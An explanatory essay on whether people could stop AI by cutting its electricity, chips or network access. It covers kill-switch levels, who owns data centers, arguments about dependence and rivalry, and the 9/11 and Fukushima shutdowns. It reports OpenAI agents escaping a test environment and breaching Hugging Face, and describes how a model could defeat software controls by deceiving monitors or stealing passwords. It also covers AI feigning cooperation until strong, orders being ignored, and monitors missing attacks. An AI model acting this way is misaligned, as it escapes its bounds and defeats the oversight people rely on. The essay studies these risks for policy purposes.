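# Could humans coordinate to cut off AI's electricity and chips?

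## What control over electricity and chips amounts to

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on many thousands of specialized chips in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city. People make those chips, own those buildings and supply that electricity, so they can in principle stop an AI system by withholding any of the three. Infrastructure leverage here means the power to stop or limit AI through its electricity, data centers, networks or chips.

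In 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills that would require developers to maintain a kill switch, according to USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*. A kill switch is any prepared way to stop an AI system quickly, such as a software command or a power disconnect. The main worry behind the bills is loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. Even with a switch in place, companies and governments might not use it, because they increasingly depend on AI and compete with one another to build it.

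### What a frontier model needs, and who owns it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model is a very large file of numbers that does nothing until chips load it and compute with it. Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon supply these chips. The chips need a building, a steady supply of electricity, cooling, network links to one another and to the outside world, and staff to replace broken parts.

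*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026. Amazon runs it for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego uses on average. Cooling and other overheads would bring the site's peak to about 1,240 MW, based on the multiplier of 1.2 that Epoch usually applies to a company like Amazon. These are estimates, and Epoch expects about one in five of its hardware figures to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. The trend is less uncertain than any single figure. Epoch calculates that the record for the largest site by computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

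Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. This concentration helps anyone who wants to use control of infrastructure as leverage, because they have few companies to approach. But the company that owns the machines often didn't build the model. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, a large site owned by SpaceXAI, which develops frontier models itself. The people who understand a model's behavior, the people who can unplug its servers and the people who run the local grid may therefore work for three different organizations.

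Government authority over AI's electricity and chips is patchy. Export controls govern who may acquire advanced chips, but not what the owner then does with them. The legal scholar Oren Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and concluded in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that none of those in force covers the servers, chips or power supply of a running system.

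### Training and serving

Training, the computation that produces a model, has usually been one very long job on a large cluster of linked chips. Running a copy of the finished model for users, called serving or inference, takes far less computing power than training. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a release note from the serving-software project vLLM, reports that Kimi K3 runs on eight current Nvidia or AMD chips. Kimi K3 is a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and anyone can download its files. Epoch's median estimate is that OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

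OpenAI has around a billion users, and serving them took roughly half of its computing capacity in 2025. For a shutdown, though, the total matters less than how easily the work can be divided. A company can spread its copies of a model over hundreds of separate sites, and each site works without the others.

Commercial pressure favors spreading AI computing across many smaller sites. Training can go wherever land and power are plentiful, but services that must respond quickly have to be near their users and network hubs, according to TeleGeography, a telecommunications research firm. Iron Mountain's *AI training vs. AI inference data centers* describes dozens of training sites of 100 MW to more than 1,000 MW each, and hundreds of serving sites of 5 to 100 MW. It forecasts that serving will make up 80% of AI power capacity by 2030, but Iron Mountain sells data center space and has an interest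 in that growth, so the forecast deserves some caution. The Electric Power Research Institute, Nvidia and two partners are studying serving sites of 5 to 20 MW at or near utility substations, the American Public Power Association reported. The internet company Akamai is extending a network across more than 4,400 locations, according to Nvidia.

Small sites are also hard to detect. Epoch finds data centers through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often infers their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. It says that sites under 100 MW are harder to find and that together they may consume a significant amount of power. Nearly the whole range Iron Mountain gives for serving models is below 100 MW. An eight-chip server in an ordinary office would leave none of the traces Epoch looks for.

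Lawmakers have also focused mostly on training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that this threshold, like its American and British counterparts, does not cover inference. A developer can improve a model's performance after training by letting it compute longer on each problem, and the threshold does not count that extra computation.

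Training and serving sites are less distinct than these figures suggest. The same data center may experiment on, train and deploy models, as Epoch AI notes, so cutting power to stop a training run could also cut off paying customers. Training might also spread across more sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training used a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, though nobody yet knows whether such methods can keep up with frontier training. For now, control over electricity and chips gives the most leverage over the training of the next frontier model and the least over finished models that many people already hold.

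### The levels at which someone can stop an AI system

Turning off the electricity is only one of several ways to stop a system. In November 2026 researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, published an explainer on the options. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, sort them by level, from the hardware up to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control of the switch, who need not be the model's developer. Each also offers narrow and broad actions. Applied to five levels, and combined with Perez's account of what a halt leaves running, the scheme looks roughly like this:

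| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who can carry it out | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Halt one request or session | Suspend a whole company's access | Service provider | The same user's work through another provider |
| Model | Stop new output for some users | Withdraw the model from everyone | Model developer | Instructions already issued; copies in other hands |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut connections among many addresses | Network or cloud operator | Computation inside the disconnected site |
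| Chip | Disconnect one chip | Stop many chips at once | Data center operator; chip maker, if the chips allow it | Copies on other chips |
| Facility | Cut power to chosen servers | Cut power to the whole data center | Data center operator or utility | Other sites; this one too, if it has backup power |

Broader interventions do more collateral damage, which is the first point Feldgoise and colleagues make to policymakers. A data center may house hospital records or payroll systems alongside AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore advises keeping AI separate from other important computing, so that unplugging a building disrupts fewer other services. Unplugging particular servers does less damage but requires knowing which ones to unplug. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) puts shutting down power infrastructure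 in the last and most destructive class of response.

An order to block some users sometimes cuts off everyone because the company can't apply it selectively. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Narrow stops have their own weakness because the activity can move. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, a program that passes the model's output to other software so that the agent can act. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness takes only 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch from one company's model to another's when a connection fails. Blocking the agent's account or withdrawing one model might only send the agent elsewhere. Perez adds that no stop at any level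 can recall messages or payments that have already gone out.

The right level of intervention depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can close the account. If an agent has escaped a test environment without its developer noticing, Feldgoise and colleagues expect the response to need several broader switches and more coordination among their owners. Whoever gives the order must first work out where the activity is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, whom to call, and how to check that the intervention worked.

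### Three uses of the leverage

Most talk of kill switches concerns an emergency in which one dangerous system is running and someone has to stop it within minutes or days, so speed matters most. The shutdown order can be narrow if responders can locate the system, and it can lapse once engineers have dealt with the fault.

Halting frontier development for months or years is a much larger undertaking. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what it might take, including tracking chips, inspecting data centers and chip factories, guarding model files against theft and perhaps restricting research that makes training cheaper. In one plan, governments act only after AI has caused substantial harm, first responding to the emergency and then building a worldwide system for monitoring chips. Another plan stops the production of new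 AI chips, which would leave existing ones running. Most of the plans in the paper rely on some technology that does not yet exist even as a working prototype.

Their paper also separates restrictions on training from restrictions on inference, which would be far more disruptive. A ban on frontier training could leave today's services running, but it would do little about a dangerous model that someone had already trained. To deal with that model, authorities would have to restrict inference. "Shutting down AI" can mean stopping one model, one facility, all frontier training or all AI services, and an argument that works for stopping one model may fail for stopping all AI services.

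The leverage can also serve as a threat. In a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, states would deter one another from building destabilizing AI by threatening to sabotage the projects. A milder threat is to cut foreign customers off from cloud and AI services. A threat can work without a shutdown, but only if the other side believes it, and it gives the other side a reason to make itself less vulnerable. The June order against Anthropic reached institutions in allied countries and made European worries about dependence on American providers more urgent, according to Lawfare. A proposed EU law would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance, with the highest reserved for services free of interference from countries outside the EU.

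### Four conditions for using it

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the off-switch argument assumes that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Those who control electricity and chips can use that control only if they are physically able to stop the system, decide in time, accept the losses, and, because companies and states compete, keep rivals from carrying on. Most of the disagreement is about the last three conditions.

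A data center without electricity stops computing. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told USA Today that stopping AI in a single building "could be trivially easy". People may not be able to stop an AI whose copies have spread to machines nobody has identified. But nearly all AI today runs in third-party data centers, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. A copy on a customer's own equipment is harder to reach.

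To decide in time, somebody must notice the problem and have the authority to act. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, nobody would have known which servers to unplug. Detection can improve. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, and its responders must now pause flagged activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Legal authority is a separate obstacle. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, doubt that US officials could lawfully cut a data center's power fast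 enough.

A shutoff would harm people who had no part in the danger. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt business workflows overnight. An official who is unsure whether an alarm is real has to weigh that fairly certain harm against a danger that may not exist.

How much a shutdown depends on rivals' cooperation varies with its purpose. A company can deal with one malfunctioning agent by shutting it down, whatever its competitors do. But if the aim is to halt frontier development, a competitor that continues can defeat that aim and also take the lead. Before deciding whether to stop, each side knows that the other could do this.

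## The case that people could and would switch AI off

One reply to worries about dependence and rivalry is that neither would matter much in a real emergency, because a plainly dangerous AI system would still need machines and electricity that people control, and every government would want it stopped. President Donald Trump gave a popular version of this view on September 2, 2026. When Bev Turner of the British channel GB News asked whether there were guardrails in case AI turned against humanity, he answered, "We'll always have something to stop them, right?" (Roll Call, 2026).

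In April, Fox Business asked Trump whether AI needs safeguards or a kill switch, and he replied that "there should be". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, agreed with him in *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). In November, Trump told CBS that the risk was manageable and that the Justice Department was already managing it. As proof, he said that the head of a large AI company had changed everything after being warned to prepare for prison. Nobody has publicly confirmed the story, according to *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc“* on the Czech site Smartmania.

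Others who hold this view are more guarded. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told ABC News that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted "somebody with the hand on the plug" and thought people must make sure the AI could not interfere. Congressman Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a kill-switch bill with a Republican colleague in July 2026. He called it "imperative" that the government have clear authority to shut down rogue models, according to his office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Trump predicts that a means of stopping AI will exist, whereas Schmidt and Lieu want someone to make sure of it. *Can't we just unplug it?* describes its author's meeting with officials at the UK Foreign Office, who were still asking whether they could "just unplug"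 a dangerous AI.

None of these people has set out the argument in full, but it is possible to build a fairly strong one from other sources.

### Why AI still depends on people

The largest AI sites are too big to hide. Mint's *Big Tech has it wrong* reports that Amazon has begun building a campus in West Texas with up to 7.65 gigawatts of gas-fired power, more than the generating capacity of some American states. A project like that needs land, turbines, fuel, transformers, construction crews and usually several kinds of permit. Someone can quickly copy a model's files to another country, but the campus stays where it is, and the authorities know who runs it.

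These sites also need constant human work. An essay in the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines, fix underground cables or replace failing servers. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, adds that much of the knowledge needed to run these systems exists only in engineers' heads and is passed on through apprenticeship and experience. An AI that killed the people who run the grid and make the chips would therefore destroy what keeps it running. Even if a very capable AI might learn to do all this work itself, AI Impacts argues, it would first have to test its whole replacement supply chain or risk its survival on skills it had never tried.

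*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that if an AI built conventional robot factories, people would see them and attack before they were finished. Until then, the AI would depend on a few data centers that are vulnerable to airstrikes, sabotage and power cuts.

This is a good argument against a sudden attempt to kill everyone, but a weaker one against an AI that leaves people alive and benefits from their work. The technicians who replace its servers might not know what the servers are doing, or might have been told that everything is fine. Also, "a few data centers" describes training frontier models better than running finished ones, which companies already do at many sites.

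AI's physical dependence on people may not last, either. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing without human labor. Physical dependence would offer no protection against such a system. One reader of the Understanding AI essay expected robots to master repair work soon, and proposed considering a ban on such robots so that computers would still need people.

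### Electricity as a separate control

Cutting electricity is also attractive because it fails for different reasons than other controls. Smuggling and stockpiling can defeat controls on chips. A model can defeat software controls by deceiving its monitors or stealing passwords, but neither method stops a technician from opening a circuit breaker by hand. If the same software runs the model, the monitoring, the cooling and the restart procedure, an intruder who takes over that software may defeat every safeguard in it at once, but a manual disconnect does not depend on that software.

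Suppose software controls fail in one emergency out of five, and a power cut fails in one out of two. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in one emergency out of ten, so even a fairly unreliable power cut halves the risk. But if everything that defeats the software also defeats the power cut, the power cut adds nothing. A hostile system would try to defeat both. Human attackers have already tried something similar with Triton, malware they designed to tamper with the safety systems that shut down industrial plants.

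Needing electricity might also slow a hostile AI down. If it had to secure fuel, backup power and cooperative staff before making an irreversible move, it would have to plan for longer, and people would have more time to notice.

Grid operators have plenty of practice at cutting off customers. In the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the state's operator cut about 20,000 MW of demand at the worst point, roughly 16 times the estimated peak demand of the Amazon site in New Carlisle. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, can make cryptocurrency miners reduce their use to 5% of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. In July 2026 the US government asked data centers on the East Coast to switch to backup generators, which meant their computers could keep running. Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reported that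 the aim was to free electricity for residents' air conditioning.

Controlling AI through its electricity supply has several serious limits. Many more companies can generate electricity than can make advanced chips. A developer can build its own power plant, divide its work among small sites or move abroad. Energy regulators may have no authority over what a computer is doing and little ability to judge whether it is dangerous. Cutting power to a building may also stop hospital or banking systems that run there, and a government could use the same power to censor opponents or favor certain firms. On this evidence, control over electricity is worth having as one of several controls, but it could not be relied on to shut AI off by itself.

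Government policy can also weaken it. In the same GB News interview, Trump praised his administration for letting data centers generate their own electricity.

### Acting alone and acting together

Every data center is in some country, and that country's government can act against it without a treaty. American states have already used some of this power. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused new grid connections for data centers in August 2026, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania moved to impose strict constraints, Mint reported. The Texas pause held back growth but turned off nothing already running. The federal order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June is a stronger example, because one government's decision took away a running model from all its users worldwide.

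The main legal objection to this view is weaker for the most dangerous AI systems. Colgan and colleagues doubt that US officials could lawfully cut a data center's power in time, but they have a moderately dangerous system in mind. They allow that officials might quickly disregard legal and organizational obstacles in a "civilizational emergency", so it may be easier to act against the worst systems than against moderately dangerous ones.

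Some emergencies would still need several governments to act. Arms-control agreements are hard to keep because each side may gain by cheating, but a government would have much less to gain by leaving an AI running that nobody controls. It would not command the AI and might be its next victim. If copies were running in three countries, each government would have its own reason to stop the ones on its territory. The governments would need to tell one another where the copies were and agree on when to act, but they would not have to give up the race to build AI, since their other models could keep running.

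I think everything here turns on how plain the emergency is.

Governments would have to agree that the system was out of control and that it threatened all of them. If it were harming only one country, that country's rivals might be slow to act. The government that owned the system might also wait if it still hoped to regain control. Monitoring is not yet good enough to settle such doubts. Axios reported that when Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times, it missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time.

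OpenAI wants to remove some of the hesitation by automating the decision. Axios reports that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". That could speed up OpenAI's response to its own agents, but it would not commit anyone else. Political leaders also have reasons to wait. Smartmania reported that Trump told CBS he would accept safeguards on AI as long as the United States did not end up far behind China. In September he urged Americans not to "kill the golden goose" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*).

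### Two costly shutdowns

Societies have sometimes shut down expensive infrastructure when they thought it was dangerous. The fastest large example is the closure of American airspace on September 11, 2001. The first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. At 9:42 the Federal Aviation Administration's command center learned that another plane had hit the Pentagon, and its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given that order before, and it was Sliney's first day in the job. About 4,500 commercial and private aircraft landed safely, by the 9/11 Commission's count, the last of them soon after noon.

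Airlines began flying again on September 13. Later that month Congress gave them $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees to cover losses from the closure and the slump in travel that followed.

So an official can order a hugely expensive stop within an hour of the first sign of danger. But Sliney had advantages that nobody responding to a rogue AI would have today. Controllers were already in radio contact with the planes, and every pilot knew how to land. People could see the danger on television. All the airlines stopped together, so none lost passengers to a competitor, and no foreign power could have overtaken the United States in aviation during a two-day closure.

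Japan's response to the Fukushima accident of March 2011 is better evidence of whether a country will bear a long shutdown. Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. In May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked one utility to halt its Hamaoka plant, which stood in an earthquake zone. He had no legal power to force the closure, but the company complied within about a week. Elsewhere, reactors closed for routine inspections and stayed closed because local governments and a frightened public would not accept a restart. The last reactor stopped on May 5, 2012, almost 14 months after the accident, though no single order had covered them all.

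Japan burned more imported gas, oil and coal, which its economy ministry estimated added ¥3.6 trillion (about $36 billion) to fuel costs in the 2013 fiscal year alone. The first complete shutdown lasted only two months. The government restarted two reactors at Ohi in July 2012 after forecasts of a summer power shortage of about 15% in the region around Osaka. But after those two closed again in September 2013, Japan went almost two years without nuclear power. By the end of 2024, only 14 of the original 54 reactors had restarted.

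Japan's case partly answers the worry about ambiguous threats, because the country kept its remaining reactors closed even though experts disagreed about how dangerous they were. But it took a catastrophe at one plant, and the rules helped. Each reactor had to stop regularly for inspection and then win acceptance to restart, whereas an AI service runs until somebody decides to stop it.

Japan's idle reactors also did not give China or South Korea a lasting strategic lead, and Japan could buy fuel abroad to replace the lost electricity. If a country shut down its own AI, however, the closest substitute might be a competitor's AI.

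## The case that dependence and rivalry would prevent a shutdown

People who doubt that anyone would shut AI off expect a harder choice than the one Japan faced. They argue that even a working shutdown mechanism might go unused, because by the time an AI system looked dangerous, hospitals, banks and armies would rely on it, and whoever switched it off first would give a rival an advantage.

Dependence mostly makes it hard to shut down models already in use, because people rely on the work they do. Rivalry is the stronger obstacle to halting frontier training, because competitors are racing to build the next model.

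### An old worry about dependence

The dependence argument predates the computer. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that banned most machinery after a treatise called "The Book of the Machines" persuaded its people to do so. The treatise argues that machines evolve much faster than animals, and that people help them evolve because useful machines are profitable. It also argues that people already depend on machines to survive. If they lost every tool and garment at once, along with the knowledge of how to make more, the human race would die out in six weeks. The treatise therefore calls for action while people can still bear the loss. The Erewhonians destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, and a civil war over the question is said to halve the population. A satire isn't evidence of what real people would do, but Butler saw that people come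 to depend on machines because they are useful, and that delay makes stopping harder.

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought a similar argument to a wide audience in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). The essay quotes a passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage troubled Joy even before he learned that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called the crimes murderous but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

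In Kaczynski's passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make without the machines, and "turning them off would amount to suicide". This happens without people deciding to hand over power or machines seizing it.

Joy also expected the most dangerous technologies of the 21st century to require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. Frontier AI does require large facilities, which is why controlling infrastructure gives people leverage over it.

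In a 2015 TED talk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that shutting off a misbehaving computer is "not necessarily so easy to do if we've grown dependent on the system" and asked where the internet's off switch was, as IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom* reported. The internet is hard to turn off both because people depend on it and because no single organization runs it. For a model that runs only in one company's data centers, only the problem of dependence applies.

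Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* suggests that people might not stop AI even if they could manage without it, because they would see no reason to. In the passage that appears as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, but engineers fix the faults and smarter systems turn out to be safer. The people who predicted disaster look foolish. By then, large industries have a stake in AI, and governments see it as vital to their economies and armies. "Too much has been invested to pull back now", Bostrom writes. But an AI might cooperate only while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong, so a long record of good behavior could mislead them when they most needed a warning.

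Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two ways of losing control of AI in *What failure looks like* (2019). In one, AI gets better at producing results that people can measure, such as profits or approval ratings, while people get less of what they really want. In the other, some AI systems come to seek influence for themselves, which ends in sudden breakdowns. In the online discussion of the post, Christiano stood by his prediction that military leaders might one day give an order and find it ignored. He also thought that video of what the AI was doing might still look fine after things had gone wrong, and that an open takeover might follow within about a year.

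The last good moment to stop could come before the emergency is plain enough to unite governments. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected that such a halfway state would not last. He argued that people whose AI was fairly trustworthy would use it to fix the remaining problems, and that people who could no longer reverse course would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

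### How dependence could build up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. It describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power. The paper is not specifically about shutdowns, but it helps explain why one might become harder to order.

The argument starts with competition, which pushes companies to rely on AI. A company that requires close human oversight will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply. AI is also easier to expand than a human workforce, because a company can copy a model for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Governments face the same pressure in defense and economic planning, where they fear falling behind other states.

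Human skills then start to decay, possibly before machines can take over the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". If a bank expects AI to handle fraud checks in five years, it has little reason to train investigators now, and students have little reason to choose that career. The paper is about skills rather than backup systems, but its reasoning applies to both, since a bank without investigators won't maintain the manual procedures they used.

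The longer a bank relies on AI to check payments for fraud, the more damage switching it off would do, even if doing so were no harder technically. In the first year, the bank could switch off its AI on a Friday and have investigators checking payments on Monday. Ten years later, it might have to choose between freezing its customers' cards and letting fraud through while it trained new staff.

Those who profit from AI also gain political influence. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Governments may come to rely on taxes from AI profits instead of taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to oil states, which can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes. A government in that position would immediately lose much of its revenue if it ordered a shutdown.

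Some of the obvious remedies for job losses could deepen dependence on AI. If AI took people's jobs and the government supported them out of AI profits, they would depend on the government for their income, and the government would depend on AI for the money.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice the problem and agree to stop, because the pressures to keep using AI reinforce one another. Limiting AI means giving up some of its benefits, and the more benefits a limit rules out, the more companies gain by getting around it. A country that limits AI alone may also fall behind countries that don't. They therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps", though they think intervention is still possible.

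The mechanism is plausible, but so far the case for it is mainly theoretical. The paper's own figures show that workers' share of US economic output has stayed around 60% for more than a century, which suggests that the economy as a whole had not moved far along this path. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, also points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A shutdown would interrupt that progress, so a scenario that assumes no interruption can't prove that people would fail to order one. The scenario does explain how a shutdown could become more damaging the longer people put it off.

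### When the rivals are states

Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher at Deakin University in Australia, makes the geopolitical case in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He doubts that the world still has the "political capacity to stop". He challenges a fairly modest proposal, in which the few developers of the most capable systems would slow down once those systems crossed agreed risk thresholds, and would check one another's compliance.

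Even this, he argues, needs trust that the United States and China don't have. Washington would not accept a freeze unless it could confirm that Beijing was complying, and Beijing would not pause while American companies were ahead. Today, each would have to slow down without knowing whether the other had. Amir thinks AI agreements could usefully borrow red lines and crisis hotlines from nuclear arms control, but that AI has no comparable means of enforcement. Inspectors can examine a uranium plant, but AI depends on data, algorithms, computing power and talent spread across the world.

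Amir's evidence is mixed. Within a year of the United States restricting exports of advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips for a Huawei phone. That is a good reason to doubt that one country can stop another by withholding a component, but it doesn't settle whether two governments could each stop their own developers. Amir also cites the US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Anthropic noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had prompted the order, so the order did little about the underlying danger, although it did stop the two models.

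Amir is also too pessimistic about inspection, at least for the largest training sites, which satellites can spot. His doubts are more justified when it comes to finding out what the chips at those sites are computing, because that is much harder.

The article ends by recommending restraints that benefit each country whatever its rivals do. One is requiring human approval for any use of lethal force, since an army whose weapons escalate without permission endangers itself first. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that its owner no longer controls. Amir's argument is therefore fairly strong against a long pause in frontier development but much weaker against stopping one runaway system.

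### Three different claims

"We could never turn it off" can mean at least three things. Stopping might be impossible. It might be possible but do more harm than good. Or everyone might be better off if all stopped, but no one would stop first.

People often confuse the claims that a shutdown would be impossible, that it would be ruinous, and that mistrust would prevent it. Kaczynski concludes that people "won't be able" to turn the machines off, but his reason is that doing so would be ruinous, not that it would be impossible. Amir writes that the world may have lost the power to stop AI's advance, but most of his argument is about mistrust. The distinction matters because the claims can't all be true of the same shutdown. For example, if a joint shutdown would do more harm than good, then it isn't a problem that nobody will go first.

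The claim that stopping is impossible is the easiest to test, because one success refutes it for that kind of shutdown. Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models refutes it for models that a company runs for its users. A surprise drill in which staff disconnected a large data center by hand and kept it off would refute it for a whole facility. Neither would prove that governments could stop every copy of a model that anyone can download. If an order went out through proper channels and had no effect, as Christiano imagined, that would be strong evidence that stopping is impossible.

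Whether a shutdown is worth its cost depends on how likely the danger is. Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping all AI services for a month would cost $2 trillion and, if a disaster were coming, would prevent $100 trillion in damage. The shutdown is worth ordering once the chance of disaster passes 2%. If deeper dependence raises the cost of the shutdown to $20 trillion, the chance has to pass 20%. Stopping can still be rational, but officials need much stronger evidence and may lose valuable time waiting for it.

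Trial shutdowns in which essential services coped could refute the claim that a shutdown would do too much harm, as could measured losses that were small next to the danger. There is already some evidence that services would cope, since hospitals and banks managed without today's AI models only a few years ago, and many of the people who ran them then still work there. If the danger is human extinction, a shutdown would do too much harm only if it were itself a catastrophe. Butler's extinction in six weeks would qualify, but he was imagining the loss of every tool and garment, and turning off AI services in 2026 would cause nothing like that.

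The claim that no one would go first would be weaker if a company or government stopped despite significant losses to itself while its rivals carried on, or if rivals agreed to stop together and kept their word. Japan's reactor closures aren't evidence against the claim, because Japan wasn't in a race. Statements by AI executives that they would slow down if others did aren't evidence against it either, because people unwilling to go first would say the same thing.

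This third claim leaves the most room for a remedy. If each side would stop once it was sure the other would too, a reliable way of checking could be enough. Whether the incentives work that way is a separate question.

### Keeping fallbacks

The main reply to the dependence argument is that people can limit how dependent they become. A fallback can be slower and more expensive than the AI it replaces. It only has to keep essential work going until engineers have fixed the problem, just as a hospital's emergency generator only has to power essential equipment. A hospital could practice working without AI one day a month, and a bank could keep enough investigators to check its largest payments by hand.

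The competition that led the bank to automate also gives it a reason to dismiss those investigators. Within one country, a regulator could require every bank to keep them, so that no bank lost business to a less careful one. Kulveit and colleagues list similar measures, including required human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human work in important sectors. Foreign competitors might still avoid the expense, but a small reserve of trained people costs far less than giving up AI, so the disadvantage need not be large.

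A stopgap might also be enough in an emergency. A reserve of staff and manual procedures could get a country through days or weeks without one provider's models, but it would help much less if all AI services stopped for years.

### What warnings can change

The other reply is that frightening incidents can change what voters and leaders will accept. In September 2026 the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI models, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which sorted people by their 2024 vote, put support for a pause at 58% on the left and 44% on the right, where 40% preferred to continue.

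Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) point out in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the poll followed a summer of "rogue" AI incidents. At the time, Anthropic employees were also warning publicly of the danger, and several company heads were calling for a slower pace. The incidents may have moved opinion, but one survey isn't enough to separate their effect from that of other news. The poll question was about a pause in building more advanced models, and someone could easily favor that pause and still be furious if a government turned off the AI they use at work.

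Worry doesn't always turn into political pressure. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed just before the summer thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Alarm can also fade. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

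Bostrom's story suggests that a warning can also fail because the problem gets fixed, since each successful repair may leave people more confident than before. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the July break-in at Hugging Face, as a responsible company should, but this also makes it easier for everyone to carry on.

Public support for restraint also has limits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Competing with China seems to matter less to them than keeping AI under human control. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought so about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll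 finds* (2026). A president who ordered American companies to stop could cite the support for human control, but opponents would ask whether China was stopping too.

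## How fast electricity to data centers could be cut

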